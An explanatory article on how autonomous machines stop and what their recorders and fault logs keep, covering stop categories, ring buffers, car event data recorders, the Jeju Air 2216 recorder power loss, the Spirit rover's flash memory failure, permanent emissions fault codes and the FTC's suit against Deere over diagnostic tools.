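# Emergency stops and fault logs in autonomous machines: what is recorded and who can read it

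## How autonomous machines stop and what they record

An autonomous machine moves and acts with little or no moment-to-moment human control. The term covers factory robot arms, drones, self-driving cars and care robots. Almost all can stop themselves when something goes wrong, and most keep some record of what they were doing at the time. An emergency stop, triggered by a person or the machine, ends hazardous motion as fast as is safe. A recorder, commonly called a "black box", is the device or software that stores data for use after an accident.

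The need for such records predates today's robots. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, believe an industrial robot first killed a person in January 1979, at a Ford casting plant. Accident investigators, they write, want to know what happened, why it happened and what would prevent a repeat. When the robot is in someone's home, investigators may be unable to establish even the basic facts. They imagine a care robot that fails to raise the alarm when an elderly woman collapses. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to find out.

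### Stopping, and what it does to the power

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power for the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce motion).

In a category 0 stop, that power goes off at once. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, calls this an uncontrolled stop. The joints of a robot arm keep turning by inertia after the motors lose power, as Doosan Robotics explains in *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*, so brakes have to clamp as soon as the power is cut. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the arm may leave its programmed path while stopping.

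In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the machine down, and the power goes off only once it has stopped. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes one robot controller that cuts the power after about one second. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for emergencies and reserves it for changing the operating mode.

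The stop categories cover power to the actuators but leave open what happens to the computer and its memory, and makers' designs differ. An emergency stop on one ABB robot cuts all power to the robot except to the circuits that release the brakes by hand. What ABB calls a safety stop or protective stop cuts power only to the motors. After a category 0 or category 1 stop on the arm described in Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category*, the whole robot is off and someone has to restart it.

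A recorder that shares its power supply with the motors loses power without warning in a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop it has power for perhaps another second, enough for ten more entries at ten a second. A recorder in a separate control cabinet may well keep running in both cases, as may one with its own battery. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system develops a fault, which is when an investigator would most want the last few entries. In a category 2 stop the recorder keeps its power and continues writing, possibly over the entries that matter.

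### Safe is not always off

A machine's safe state is the condition it moves to after a fault so that it does no further harm. For a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, cutting power to the motors and clamping the brakes is nearly enough, but a clamped arm can still pin a person against a fixture. That is presumably why ABB keeps the brake-release circuits live, so that someone can free the joints and push the arm away by hand.

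A multirotor drone cannot stop safely by cutting power in flight, because it stays up only while its rotors turn. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at 50 metres hits the ground in a little over three seconds, at more than 100 km/h. Designers therefore program a faulty drone to hover, fly back to its launch point or descend under power, and to switch off its motors only after landing.

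A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second and needs working brakes and steering to stop in a sensible place. The safe state for an automated vehicle is called the minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash, and calls the manoeuvre that leads there a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some UN texts of 2026 use "mitigated risk condition" instead, according to a summary by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. Because a car may stop in a bad place, such as a live traffic lane, the Commission's rules allow an operator, on board or remote, to ask the stopped car to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

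A drone or a car normally keeps its electronics running while reaching its safe state, and a car often keeps them running long afterward. Whether this helps the recorder depends on how its memory works.

### Ring buffers, triggers and locks

Storage is finite, so many recorders use a ring buffer, a fixed number of slots in which the newest record overwrites the oldest. A buffer that holds 30 seconds at 10 records a second has 30 × 10 = 300 slots. Record 301 goes into slot 1, record 302 into slot 2, and so on.

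If the machine has an accident and logging continues for another 40 seconds, the machine writes 400 new records. The first 300 replace everything from before the accident, and the last 100 replace the first 100 written after it. The buffer is then full of genuine records from 10 to 40 seconds after the accident, but contains nothing about the accident itself.

A trigger solves this problem. It is a condition, such as an impact or hard braking, that makes the recorder save a stretch of data. If the trigger locks the buffer at the moment of impact, all 300 slots hold data from the 30 seconds before it. Nothing after the impact is saved, so a designer may let the recorder run briefly before it locks.

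| When writing stops | Kept from before the accident | Kept from after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| At the accident | 30 seconds | Nothing |
| 5 seconds later | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 30 seconds later | Nothing | 30 seconds |
| 40 seconds later | Nothing | Seconds 10 to 40 only |

A lock does not protect data in volatile memory, such as a computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. Non-volatile memory, such as flash, keeps them. Car recorders use both. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN commission that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many countries beyond it, uses "capture" for holding data in a volatile buffer that the recorder constantly refreshes, and "record" for saving it into non-volatile memory. The recorder saves the data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or similar device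 fires.

An airbag deployment also locks the record so that later events cannot overwrite it. A lesser impact usually leaves the record unlocked, and newer events then replace older ones, by default starting with the oldest. The rule requires room for at least three events. If a recorder holds only three and the car hits a post too gently to fire the airbags, three more impacts above the threshold, perhaps some of them in a tow yard, could erase the record of that collision.

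Copying data from volatile to non-volatile memory takes time and energy, and the car's battery may no longer be supplying power. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, the energy usually comes from one or more capacitors, which store electrical charge and must hold enough for the entire transfer. The rule also extends the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds at 2 samples a second to 20 seconds at 10 samples a second, which increases the number of samples from 10 to 200 for each of the seven measurements involved.

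Manufacturers and suppliers objected that they would need bigger memory chips, larger capacitors and new circuit boards. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change takes minor software work and a little extra memory. The campaigners look right about memory, since 7 × 200 is only 1,400 values per crash, a few kilobytes at most. The objection about capacitors is stronger, because more data takes longer to write and the charge has to last until writing finishes. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) kept the requirement but gave the industry more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

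### Five kinds of record

People use "black box" for almost anything that logs data. Five kinds of record come up after accidents, and they differ a good deal in what investigators can get from them.

| Record | Purpose | Usual span | Usual reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorder | Explaining air accidents | Roughly the last 25 hours of flight data | Government accident investigators |
| Event data recorder (EDR) | Reconstructing a car crash | Seconds before and during the impact | Crash investigators with a retrieval tool |
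| Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) | Showing when the automated system was in control and what it did | Months of time-stamped events | Authorities and investigators, as national law allows |
| Diagnostic fault memory | Guiding repairs | Until someone clears the code, or the fault stays away long enough | Mechanics |
| Telemetry | Running and improving a fleet | As long as the company chooses | The maker or operator |

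Of these, the flight recorder collects the most data. It automatically records thousands of parameters, as Winfield and colleagues note, and stores them in crash-protected memory. Aviation also has a legal culture that cars and robots mostly lack, in which information collected by a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support lawsuits.

An event data recorder (EDR) is much more limited. According to NHTSA, 99.5 percent of American light vehicles of model year 2021 have one. Its weakness so far has been the short period it records. NHTSA cites a Virginia Tech study in which five seconds of data missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes and 88 percent of road departures. Twenty seconds would cover the driver's actions in about 90 percent of the cases studied.

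Even a complete EDR record may not show whether a person or the software was driving an automated car, though it can show that the car was doing 70 km/h with the brake off. The DSSAD helps establish who was driving. Under the UNECE regulation on automated lane keeping, it stores an entry each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, with the reason where there is one and the time to within a second. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe work on a successor meant for safety monitoring as well as for investigating incidents. The DSSAD and EDR complement each other because the DSSAD records the date and time, which the UN rule for EDRs leaves out, while the EDR records speed and braking.

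Diagnostic fault memory is meant for repair shops. When a self-test detects a specific malfunction, the machine stores a standard numeric fault code, often with a snapshot of conditions at that moment. These codes are limited evidence of how the machine behaved. The European Commission's rules define a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of some intended behaviour, so a machine can have a stored fault code for weeks and still work normally. If every part passes its self-test but the software misjudges what is in front of the machine, the machine can hit someone without storing a code.

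Telemetry is data that a machine sends to its maker or operator over a network, so it survives if the machine is destroyed. But it stops when the connection fails, and it contains only what the company chose to send. It is also stored on the company's computers, so outsiders usually have to ask for it.

### Copying a record, and tampering with one

An investigator who finds a damaged robot should not switch it on, because starting it writes new log entries, which overwrite old ones if the log is a ring buffer. It is safer to make a forensic image, an exact copy of the storage device made without starting the robot, so that the original stays unchanged. Examiners check the copy by comparing its hash, a short value that changes if the data change, with the hash of the original.

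The *Digital Evidence Dictionary* (2023) uses "data acquisition" for copying a whole device, one partition of it or only selected files. A copy of selected files will miss deleted material that remains elsewhere on the disk. NHTSA uses "imaging" and "downloading" interchangeably for reading out an EDR, which leaves the original data intact but copies only the recorder's stored data, not everything on the chip.

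Chain of custody is the paperwork that goes with the copy. NIST's *Chain of Custody*, a definition from the US standards institute, requires a record of each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. A newer definition, in NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, starts the record at the "point of collection". This is a limitation for autonomous machines, because the maker or operator may have had the wreck, or its data, for days before any investigator collected anything. EDRs offer a modest check. The UN rule has separate counts for how many times the vehicle had powered up by the time of the crash and by the time of the download, and a large gap between them means that somebody kept switching the vehicle on after the crash.

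Access to a record can mean the power to read it, delete it or alter it. Someone who reads it learns what happened, and perhaps private information about the driver. Deleting it leaves a gap that an investigator may notice. Altering it is worse, because a well-made false record looks like a true one. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others. Encryption keeps a stranger from reading a file but not from erasing it. The lock on an EDR record stops the next crash from overwriting it, but may not stop a technician with the right tool from doing so.

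*Light-Vehicle Event Data Recorder Technologies* (Gabler, Tsoi and colleagues, 2020) catalogued commercially available services and tools for tampering with airbag control modules, which commonly house the event data recorder (EDR). More recently, an IEEE vehicle technology group told NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to obtain or delete crash data, and proposed locking the data with digital keys.

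Five questions are worth asking after any accident with an autonomous machine: what the machine recorded, whether the record was stored on board or on a company's servers, how long it would have lasted, who could read it, and who could delete or alter it before an investigator arrived.

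## Recorders that failed with the machine: Jeju Air Flight 2216 and the Spirit rover

Designers of recorders for other machines often model them on the airliner's "black box". An airliner carries two. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and engine output, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, radio calls and background noise. An insulated metal shell protects each recorder's memory.

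### What the shell protects

EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, sets the survival tests in its standard ED-112A. The memory must stay readable after a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity lasting 6.5 milliseconds, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, ten hours at 260 °C, and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. Other tests check whether the shell can be pierced by a steel pin or crushed.

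A working recorder can miss the end of a flight because its power normally comes from generators on the engines, which can stop before the flight ends. Some aircraft carry a backup battery, called a recorder independent power supply. According to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Implementation of Auxiliary Power Units for Black Boxes*, this battery keeps the voice recorder running for about ten minutes after the main supply fails. The rules do not require one for the data recorder, on the reasoning that an aircraft without power generates no data.

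Custody of the recorders follows Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. The annex makes the country where the accident happened responsible for the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each appoint a representative, according to JTSB's *運輸安全委員会年報 2026* (2026), the annual report of Japan's transport safety board. The investigating country must have the recorders read without delay and can use a foreign laboratory if it lacks the equipment. The airline and the manufacturer take part as advisers to a national team.

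### Four minutes and seven seconds

On 29 December 2024 Jeju Air Flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800 from Bangkok with 181 people on board, landed on its belly at Muan International Airport in South Korea. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment that held navigation antennas. Only two people survived, both cabin crew.

South Korea's Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board (ARAIB) transcribed the voice recording itself and prepared the data recorder for shipment to the United States, the German broadcaster DW reported. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then analysed both recorders and concluded that they had stopped about four minutes before the crash, according to ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record*.

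According to ARAIB's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025), both recorders stopped at 08:58:50, when the aircraft was at 498 feet (about 150 metres) and 161 knots (about 300 km/h). It hit the embankment at 09:02:57, so the recordings lack the last 4 minutes and 7 seconds before impact.

The preliminary report gives no reason for the stop. Some of the explanation comes from a five-page update that ARAIB wrote in July 2025. The board withheld it after the victims' families objected that it seemed to blame the pilots, but journalists obtained copies. According to Reuters' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed*, the update put the shutdown of the left engine 19 seconds after the bird strike. The recorders stopped five seconds after that, The Spokesman-Review reported. Counting back from the published times gives this sequence:

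| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:57:50 | The control tower warns the crew about birds |
| About 08:58:26 | Birds hit the aircraft |
| About 08:58:45 | The crew shut down the left engine |
| 08:58:50 | Both recorders stop |
| 08:58:56 | The crew make a distress call |
| 09:02:57 | The aircraft hits the embankment |

The Korea Times (2025) reported in January 2025 that it was still unclear whether the voice recorder had captured the distress call. According to ARAIB's times, the recorder stopped six seconds before the call.

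### Where the electricity went

The recorders themselves were probably working. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* pointed out that the aircraft's automatic position broadcasts stopped at the same moment. A fault inside one recorder would not also stop the other recorder and a radio transmitter, but a loss of electrical power would stop all three.

The cause of the power loss is less clear. The authorities initially suspected that both engines had shut down, according to Claims Journal's *Crashed Jeju Jet's Black Box Failure Shows Gap in Power Systems* (2025). In *Jeju Air* (2025), the aviation journalist David Learmount found it hard to see how ducks weighing about 400 grams each could cut the electricity, and wondered whether they had damaged wiring in the landing gear bay.

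The July update suggests a simpler start to the failure. Each engine on a 737 drives its own generator, and Gulf News' *South Korea's deadly Jeju Air crash* reports that shutting down the left engine disabled its generator. But the right engine was still running, and the update describes it as "generating output sufficient for flight". One generator should be enough to power the recorders, so the right one must also have stopped supplying power, or its power did not reach them. The right engine had surged (the airflow through it broke down violently), and a generator disconnects when its output is too far from normal. A disconnection after the surge would fit the timing, but ARAIB has not published an explanation.

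A flight recorder can resume recording after an aircraft loses both generators. The NTSB describes a flight from Fort Lauderdale to Jacksonville on which both failed at about 2,000 feet. A small emergency turbine dropped into the airstream, the crew started the auxiliary power unit (a small extra engine with its own generator), and the flight data resumed after a gap of about 56 seconds. The Jeju aircraft, a 737-800, had no emergency turbine. According to The Spokesman-Review, it is still not known whether its backup generator was working.

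### What other evidence could replace

Investigators still had considerable evidence. A security camera had filmed the aircraft close to a flock of birds. ARAIB found feathers and blood in both engines, and DNA tests identified the birds as Baikal teal, a small duck. Investigators examined the engines in May 2025 and found no defects apart from bird and crash damage, Reuters reported. A source told Reuters there was "clear evidence" that the crew had shut off the less damaged engine, and cited the voice recorder, computer data and a switch found in the wreckage.

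The recorders were still running when that engine stopped, so they captured the most disputed decision of the flight, but they captured nothing the crew did afterwards. Video shows the aircraft touching down gently about two thirds of the way along the runway, with its wings level and its flaps and landing gear up. Learmount sees no way to tell from the available data whether a hydraulic fault kept the gear up or whether the pilots, with very little time, forgot to lower it. The voice recorder might have settled this, because pilots struggling with stuck landing gear would probably have talked about it.

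### A battery the rules did not require

A ten-minute battery would have powered the recorders for more than twice the length of the missing period. South Korea requires one only on aircraft first certified as airworthy after January 2018, Asia Business Daily reported. The Jeju aircraft dated from 2009 and did not have one. Warnings about this weakness go back more than two decades, according to Claims Journal.

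In March 2025 the transport ministry presented a plan to extend the rule to older aircraft, but only when a Korean airline newly brings one into service. Aircraft already in service would be exempt. The ministry cited the length of the technical review and the cost, which it put at hundreds of millions of won (a few hundred thousand dollars). Leased aircraft would also need their owners' consent. The accident aircraft, which Jeju Air had leased since 2017, would have been exempt. To put milder pressure on airlines with exempt aircraft, the ministry planned to name the aircraft without a battery and count the equipment in their safety assessments.

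The reasoning for leaving out the data recorder is also slightly oversimplified. The crew made their distress call six seconds after the recorders stopped, so at least one radio still had power. Other equipment may have had it too, and a data recorder with its own power supply might have captured a few useful measurements from that equipment.

FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, raises the length of voice recordings on newly built aircraft from 2 hours to 25. It covers commercial aircraft with room for 30 or more passengers built since 16 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). The longer recording helps when a crew keeps flying after an incident, because the recorder is a ring buffer and would otherwise overwrite the relevant conversation.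 It would not have helped at Muan, where the recorder had no power.

### Who has the evidence now

Annex 13 gave a state body, ARAIB, control of the Jeju recordings, but it did not ensure that ARAIB would work quickly or openly. ARAIB had planned its final report for June 2026. In September its investigation was still under way, according to The Korea Times' *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (2026), and police said they needed its findings to determine the full causes and who was responsible. The pilots' union and the families have asked ARAIB to release the evidence behind its conclusions. Greg Feith, a former NTSB investigator who read the leaked update, called it "cryptic".

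Police searched the board's offices in December 2025, according to NewsTomato's report on the board's independence, *(단독)인하대 총장이 위원장인 사조위…전문위원 7명 중 6명 한진 쪽 인사* (2026). The board's chairman has since become president of a university owned by Hanjin, Korean Air's parent group, and six of the seven experts on its aviation advisory committee have links to Hanjin. Jeju Air does not belong to Hanjin, so the conflict of interest in this case is indirect at most.

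Custody of the wreckage looks worse. Lee (2026) reported in *제주항공 참사 로컬라이저 둔덕 재수색 완료...기체 잔해 62.1㎏ 수습* that a renewed search of the embankment in October 2026, almost 22 months after the crash, recovered another 62.1 kg of aircraft debris. A week later, Edaily's *제주항공 참사 재수색 마무리…김포공항 보관 잔해서도 유해 추정물 발견* (2026) reported that searchers had found suspected human remains in wreckage stored at Gimpo airport. If nobody had searched the stored wreckage carefully enough to find them earlier, small parts that matter to the investigation could have been missed too.

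Families of 53 victims are suing Boeing in the United States, partly to obtain documents. Courts there can order a company to hand over relevant records before trial and can penalise it for destroying them. The documents the families want include Boeing's files on the 737-800's electrical system and emergency power supply, which could show how the aircraft should have behaved after losing a generator.

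### How Spirit ran out of memory

The Jeju recorders stopped because the aircraft lost power, but on NASA's Spirit rover the storage disabled the machine. Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004 and fell almost silent on 21 January, its 18th Martian day, or sol. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), and Tracy Neilson, who led the work on fault protection, later described the failure in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*. They wrote that the trouble began with the way the rover kept track of deleted files.

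Spirit stored its scientific and engineering data as files in 224 megabytes of flash memory. A commercial software library kept an index of these files in working memory and rebuilt it every time the computer started. When the rover deleted a file, the library marked the file's entry as deleted but kept the entry's memory for new files to reuse. The index therefore took up enough memory for the largest number of files each directory had ever held.

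Two wrong settings turned this flaw into a breakdown. The first let the index, which started with 256 kilobytes, take more memory in blocks of the same size without limit. The computer normally had a little over 4 megabytes free, so about 16 extra blocks would exhaust it. The second made the system silently suspend any task that asked for memory when none was left, instead of returning an error.

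On sol 18 the rover was testing a motor that moves a mirror in one of its instruments. The test created a large number of small files, and this loop began:

1. The index needed more memory than the computer had left, and the system suspended the task that was writing the files.
2. A health monitor, which looks for suspended tasks, found this one and restarted the computer.
3. On starting, the software read the whole flash file system to rebuild the index, which filled the working memory again.
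4. The next attempt to create a file ran out of memory, and the system suspended the task once more.

The health monitor was working as designed, and restarting fixes many software faults, but this one came back from non-volatile memory each time. The software waited 15 minutes before each of the first two restarts and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern, to give people on Earth time to step in. Spirit restarted more than 130 times before they regained control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

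### Awake all night

Spirit normally switched off most of its electronics at night to save its batteries. The shutdown software first had to bring the flash memory to rest, which required a lock that only one task could hold at a time. The suspended task still held that lock, and the shutdown software had no limit on how long it would wait for it, so it waited forever and the computer stayed on.

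Spirit's batteries ran down. Early on sol 21, between 04:28 and 06:15 local time, a separate hardware circuit disconnected them to keep them from draining completely, which finally switched the electronics off. The mission clock, which drew power directly from the batteries, kept the correct time. Shutting down at night was part of Spirit's safe state, but because of a fault in its data storage, the rover could reach that state only through this last-resort circuit.

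The same lock kept the engineers from reading the rover's records. Telemetry from before the fault was undamaged in the flash, but the task that should have sent it could not open the file system. One transmission contained the same block of data 11 times, because the radio kept repeating the last block in its buffer. On sol 20 a passing orbiter relayed 73 megabits from Spirit, most of it filler and none of it recorded data. The engineers concluded that the software was not reading files from the flash, and they came to see the flash and its file system as the most likely sources of the fault.

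According to a press article reposted on the Information Security News mailing list, someone on the team remembered that an earlier upload of part of a utility program had failed. The engineers modelled the consequences and found the setting that suspends a task when memory runs out. One of them said the operating system had been "doing exactly what we'd told it to do".

### Starting without the flash

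Spirit had an emergency command for starting in what the engineers called crippled mode. The rover's hardware handled the command by itself, so it worked even when the software did not. The command set a few bits that the software checked at startup. If they were set, the software ignored the flash memory and created an empty file system with the same name in working memory, and all the other programs ran as usual. The new file system was about a tenth of the size of the one in flash and lost its contents whenever the power went off.

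On sol 21 the team sent the command repeatedly for more than two and a half hours, and this time the rover started properly. The engineers then told it to shut down for 24 hours and, half an hour later, asked for a signal. Neither that signal nor a second one came, which showed that the shutdown had worked. The bits were volatile too, so the team had to send the command again every morning. Reeves and Neilson write that NASA might well have lost the rover without crippled mode, an idea inherited from the Mars Pathfinder mission.

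### Saving the evidence before erasing it

Erasing the flash at once would have been the quickest repair, but it would have destroyed the record of what had gone wrong, so the team spent the next 11 sols on diagnosis and recovery. They could not read the flash in the usual way while the rover was in crippled mode and had to invent other ways. They copied out files, searched the memory for logged events, recovered the telemetry that Spirit had recorded on sol 18 and traced the suspended task. A full forensic image was hardly practical, because even at 73 megabits per orbiter pass, 224 megabytes would have taken about 25 passes.

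On sol 27 the team deleted many old files left over from the flight to Mars, along with their directories, which freed the memory. Spirit then started normally and stayed on, which strongly supported the diagnosis. But the failed writes and restarts had corrupted some of the data, so they decided to wipe the flash completely.

They erased the flash in small pieces on sol 32, after putting a spare copy of the flight software in working memory. After each piece, they checked that both stored copies of the flight software were intact, and the procedure would have halted at the first error. Then they reformatted the flash, and the rover returned to normal operation.

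The most useful record was already on Earth. Since launch, Spirit had been sending figures that showed its free memory shrinking. The usual analysis tools could not read the format, and only a few members of the software team knew the figures existed. One ground rehearsal had shown the same decline, but nobody had analysed that either.

Choosing which mistake to call the cause is partly a matter of judgment. The summary of NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly (2004)* attributes the failure to the two wrong settings, while Reeves and Neilson put the library's design first. They concede that a fixed limit on the index would have prevented the crash, but they decided against adding one because it might have exposed other untested behaviour and the rover's limited life restricted the time for testing.

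New software in April 2004 cleared deleted entries before each start and made the rover enter crippled mode by itself after repeated restarts. It also limited how long the shutdown software would wait for the flash, and let engineers make crippled mode permanent with a bit in non-volatile memory.

Spirit was still running five years later, with occasional storage trouble. JPL's *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events* describes three times in ten days in April 2009 when the rover failed to save data to flash, for reasons not yet known. In 2013, errors in the flash memory of a later rover, Curiosity, also kept its main computer from turning off to recharge. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, ground controllers had to switch to the backup computer.

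### An accident with no recorder

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity carried no crash recorder on its last flight, on 18 January 2024. "You don't have any black boxes or eyewitnesses", its first pilot, Håvard Grip, said in JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). Investigators relied on telemetry sent during the flight and photographs taken afterwards. The telemetry showed that about 20 seconds after take-off the navigation system could no longer find enough features on the smooth sand to track the helicopter's motion. Twelve seconds later the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. Photographs of the site indicated that it had been moving sideways too fast when it landed. Investigators think the hard landing on a slope tilted it so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. Grip called this the most likely of several possible scenarios.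 The team had live data from the seconds before touchdown, which the Jeju investigators lack, but they inferred the break-up from photographs.

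## Fault codes during a repair: permanent codes in cars and dealer tools for tractors

The engineers who repaired Spirit spent 11 sols on diagnosis and recovery before wiping its flash memory. A mechanic with a customer waiting has little reason to be so careful, and several ordinary repair steps delete data that an investigator might want later.

| Step in the repair | What it destroys | What preserves the data |
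|---|---|---|
| Clearing the fault codes | The codes, the operating data saved with them and the results of recent self-tests | Saving a full readout first |
| Disconnecting the battery | Anything in memory that needs constant power, which in many cars includes the codes | Non-volatile memory, or a readout beforehand |
| Updating the software | The version that was running when the fault occurred, and sometimes the codes too | Noting the version number and keeping a copy of the old software |
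| Replacing a control unit | Everything stored in the old unit, if the workshop discards it | Keeping the old unit, labelled and switched off |

A control unit is one of the small computers that run a vehicle's engine, brakes and other systems. When a repairer replaces one, the old unit should stay off until an examiner has copied its memory, as a damaged robot should.

Capital One's *PDTC*, a guide for car owners, explains that mechanics clear a code after replacing a part to see whether it comes back. But clearing the code also deletes its freeze frame, a stored snapshot of data such as engine speed, load and coolant temperature. The freeze frame shows whether the engine was cold, idling or under heavy load when it misfired, while the code may show only that it misfired.

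Software updates are a bigger problem for automated machines, where the fault may lie in the software itself. Any test after the update shows how the new version behaves. The maker probably has a copy of the old version, but the investigator has to get it from the company under investigation.

### A code that a scan tool cannot clear

California's emissions inspection, Smog Check, includes an electronic readout of a car's fault codes. A driver with a lit warning light could clear the codes shortly beforehand to try to pass. Clearing them also marks the car's self-tests as incomplete, which can alert the inspector. But under an older rule in the California Code of Regulations, a car from 2001 or later failed for incomplete self-tests only if there was more than one. A driver could therefore pass with a hidden fault if the only self-test that had not yet run was the one that would find it.

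Permanent fault codes, found on cars from model year 2010 onwards, close most of this gap. YOUCANIC's *Permanent Code*, a vendor's glossary, says they are meant to stop people from clearing codes to hide unrepaired faults. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller describes the US federal rules on car diagnostics as similar to California's.

When the warning light comes on, the car stores the permanent code as a second copy of the ordinary code. This copy is in protected non-volatile memory, so disconnecting the battery does not erase it. Mechanics can read the permanent code with a scan tool plugged into the car's diagnostic port, but they cannot erase it with the tool.

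Only the car's own diagnostic system can erase a permanent code. According to *Permanent Diagnostic Trouble Codes*, a guide from the Bureau of Automotive Repair, which runs Smog Check, the underlying problem must first be fixed. The car must then be driven long enough for the self-test that found the problem to run again. If the test finds nothing wrong, the car erases the code.

Smog Check began failing cars for permanent codes in July 2019. To estimate the effect beforehand, the Bureau of Automotive Repair studied 301,399 initial inspections from January and February 2018 (slides, *Permanent Diagnostic Trouble Codes*, 2018). Of the 290,729 cars that passed, 547, or about one in 530, had a permanent code for the fuel-vapour system, an incomplete self-test for that system and recently cleared codes. The Bureau expected the new criterion to fail about 275 more cars a month, raising the failure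 rate from 3.5 to 3.7 percent, and expected the number to rise as cars aged. Some of the 547 owners may have been cheating, and others may have come straight from an honest repair. The car's memory looks the same in both cases until the self-test has run.

### One leak, from detection to repair

Suppose the seal on a car's fuel cap cracks and petrol vapour leaks out. The car's memory would change like this:

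| Event | Warning light | Ordinary code and freeze frame | Permanent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self-test finds the leak | Off | Stored as "pending" | None |
| On a later drive, the self-test finds it again | On | Stored as confirmed | Stored |
| The owner clears the codes with a scan tool | Off | Deleted | Still stored |
| The car goes to Smog Check the next day | Off | None | Still stored, so the car fails |
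| The owner replaces the cap | Off | None | Still stored |
| The self-test runs again and finds no leak | Off | None | Erased by the car |

After the third step, the permanent code still showed an inspector that the car had a vapour leak, so the owner could not hide it. But the freeze frame, which recorded the conditions in which the car first detected the leak, was lost.

An owner who replaces the cap without clearing the codes keeps more of the fault record. For most faults, the warning light and the "permanent" code can clear after three drives on which the self-test finds nothing, but the ordinary code stays for at least 40 engine warm-ups.

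Inspectors ignore a permanent code if the car has completed 15 warm-ups and 200 miles (about 320 km) since someone last cleared its codes. Most cars finish their self-tests well before that, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair, and the exception is for drivers whose cars take longer. Even when inspectors ignore the code, it stays in the car's memory until the self-test passes.

### Letting only the machine erase the record

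The car's owner wants to pass the inspection and the mechanic wants to finish the job, so both have a motive to hide a fault, but neither can delete a permanent code without doing the repair. This works well for a steady, measurable fault such as a cracked seal, which will fail the same test every time until somebody replaces it.

Permanent codes work less well for a fault that comes and goes. A loose connector that fails only in wet weather may pass its self-test on a dry day, and the car will then erase the code even though nobody has repaired it. Permanent codes also depend on the maker programming the self-test correctly. Before the 2019 change, the Bureau of Automotive Repair had to work with manufacturers and the state's air regulator to correct problems with some makers' permanent codes.

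A successful repair erases the permanent code. This suits emissions inspectors, who need to know whether a fault exists today, but accident investigators need to know whether it existed on the day of the accident. A better design for accidents would keep the entry, mark the fault as repaired, and record the dates of both the fault and the repair.

California's diagnostic rules are also about emissions. They do not require a permanent code for a fault in the steering or in an automated car's cameras, so a mechanic may be able to erase all record of such a fault with an ordinary scan tool.

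After its codes are cleared, a heavy diesel truck may need dozens of warm-ups, thousands of miles and hundreds of hours of running to complete every self-test again, according to the California Air Resources Board. The board advises owners to avoid clearing codes if they can. A truck that crashes in that period may have no recent self-test results for some of its systems.

### Deere's two tools

Any workshop can read a car's emissions codes with a generic scan tool, which works across manufacturers. Reading a tractor's codes is harder. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere machinery, for keeping its full diagnostic tool from farmers and independent mechanics. Five states are co-plaintiffs in the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February.

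Deere had two versions of the tool, both called Service ADVISOR. Authorised dealers had the full version, which let them run diagnostic tests, read and clear codes, calibrate control units, install software and search a database of known problems and solutions. Farmers could buy a reduced version, which gave less diagnostic information and could not install software on control units or open the database. It cost $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal. A Deere employee wrote that the price would put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

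Deere called the lawsuit baseless. In a statement on the day of the suit, Deere (2025) pointed out that the reduced tool already let owners clear codes and take diagnostic readings. The company had also just announced that owners would soon be able to reprogram Deere-made control units.

So farmers had some access to their fault codes, but they often could not tell whether a code required a dealer. Across 14 equipment families, the FTC identified 2,958 codes that only a dealer could resolve. Just 185 of them, or 6 percent, came with a message to contact a dealer. Deere had no list of the codes an owner could resolve alone, and a company witness estimated that compiling one would take 16 hours of expert work per model. Tools from other companies, such as Bosch, could not read and clear every Deere code.

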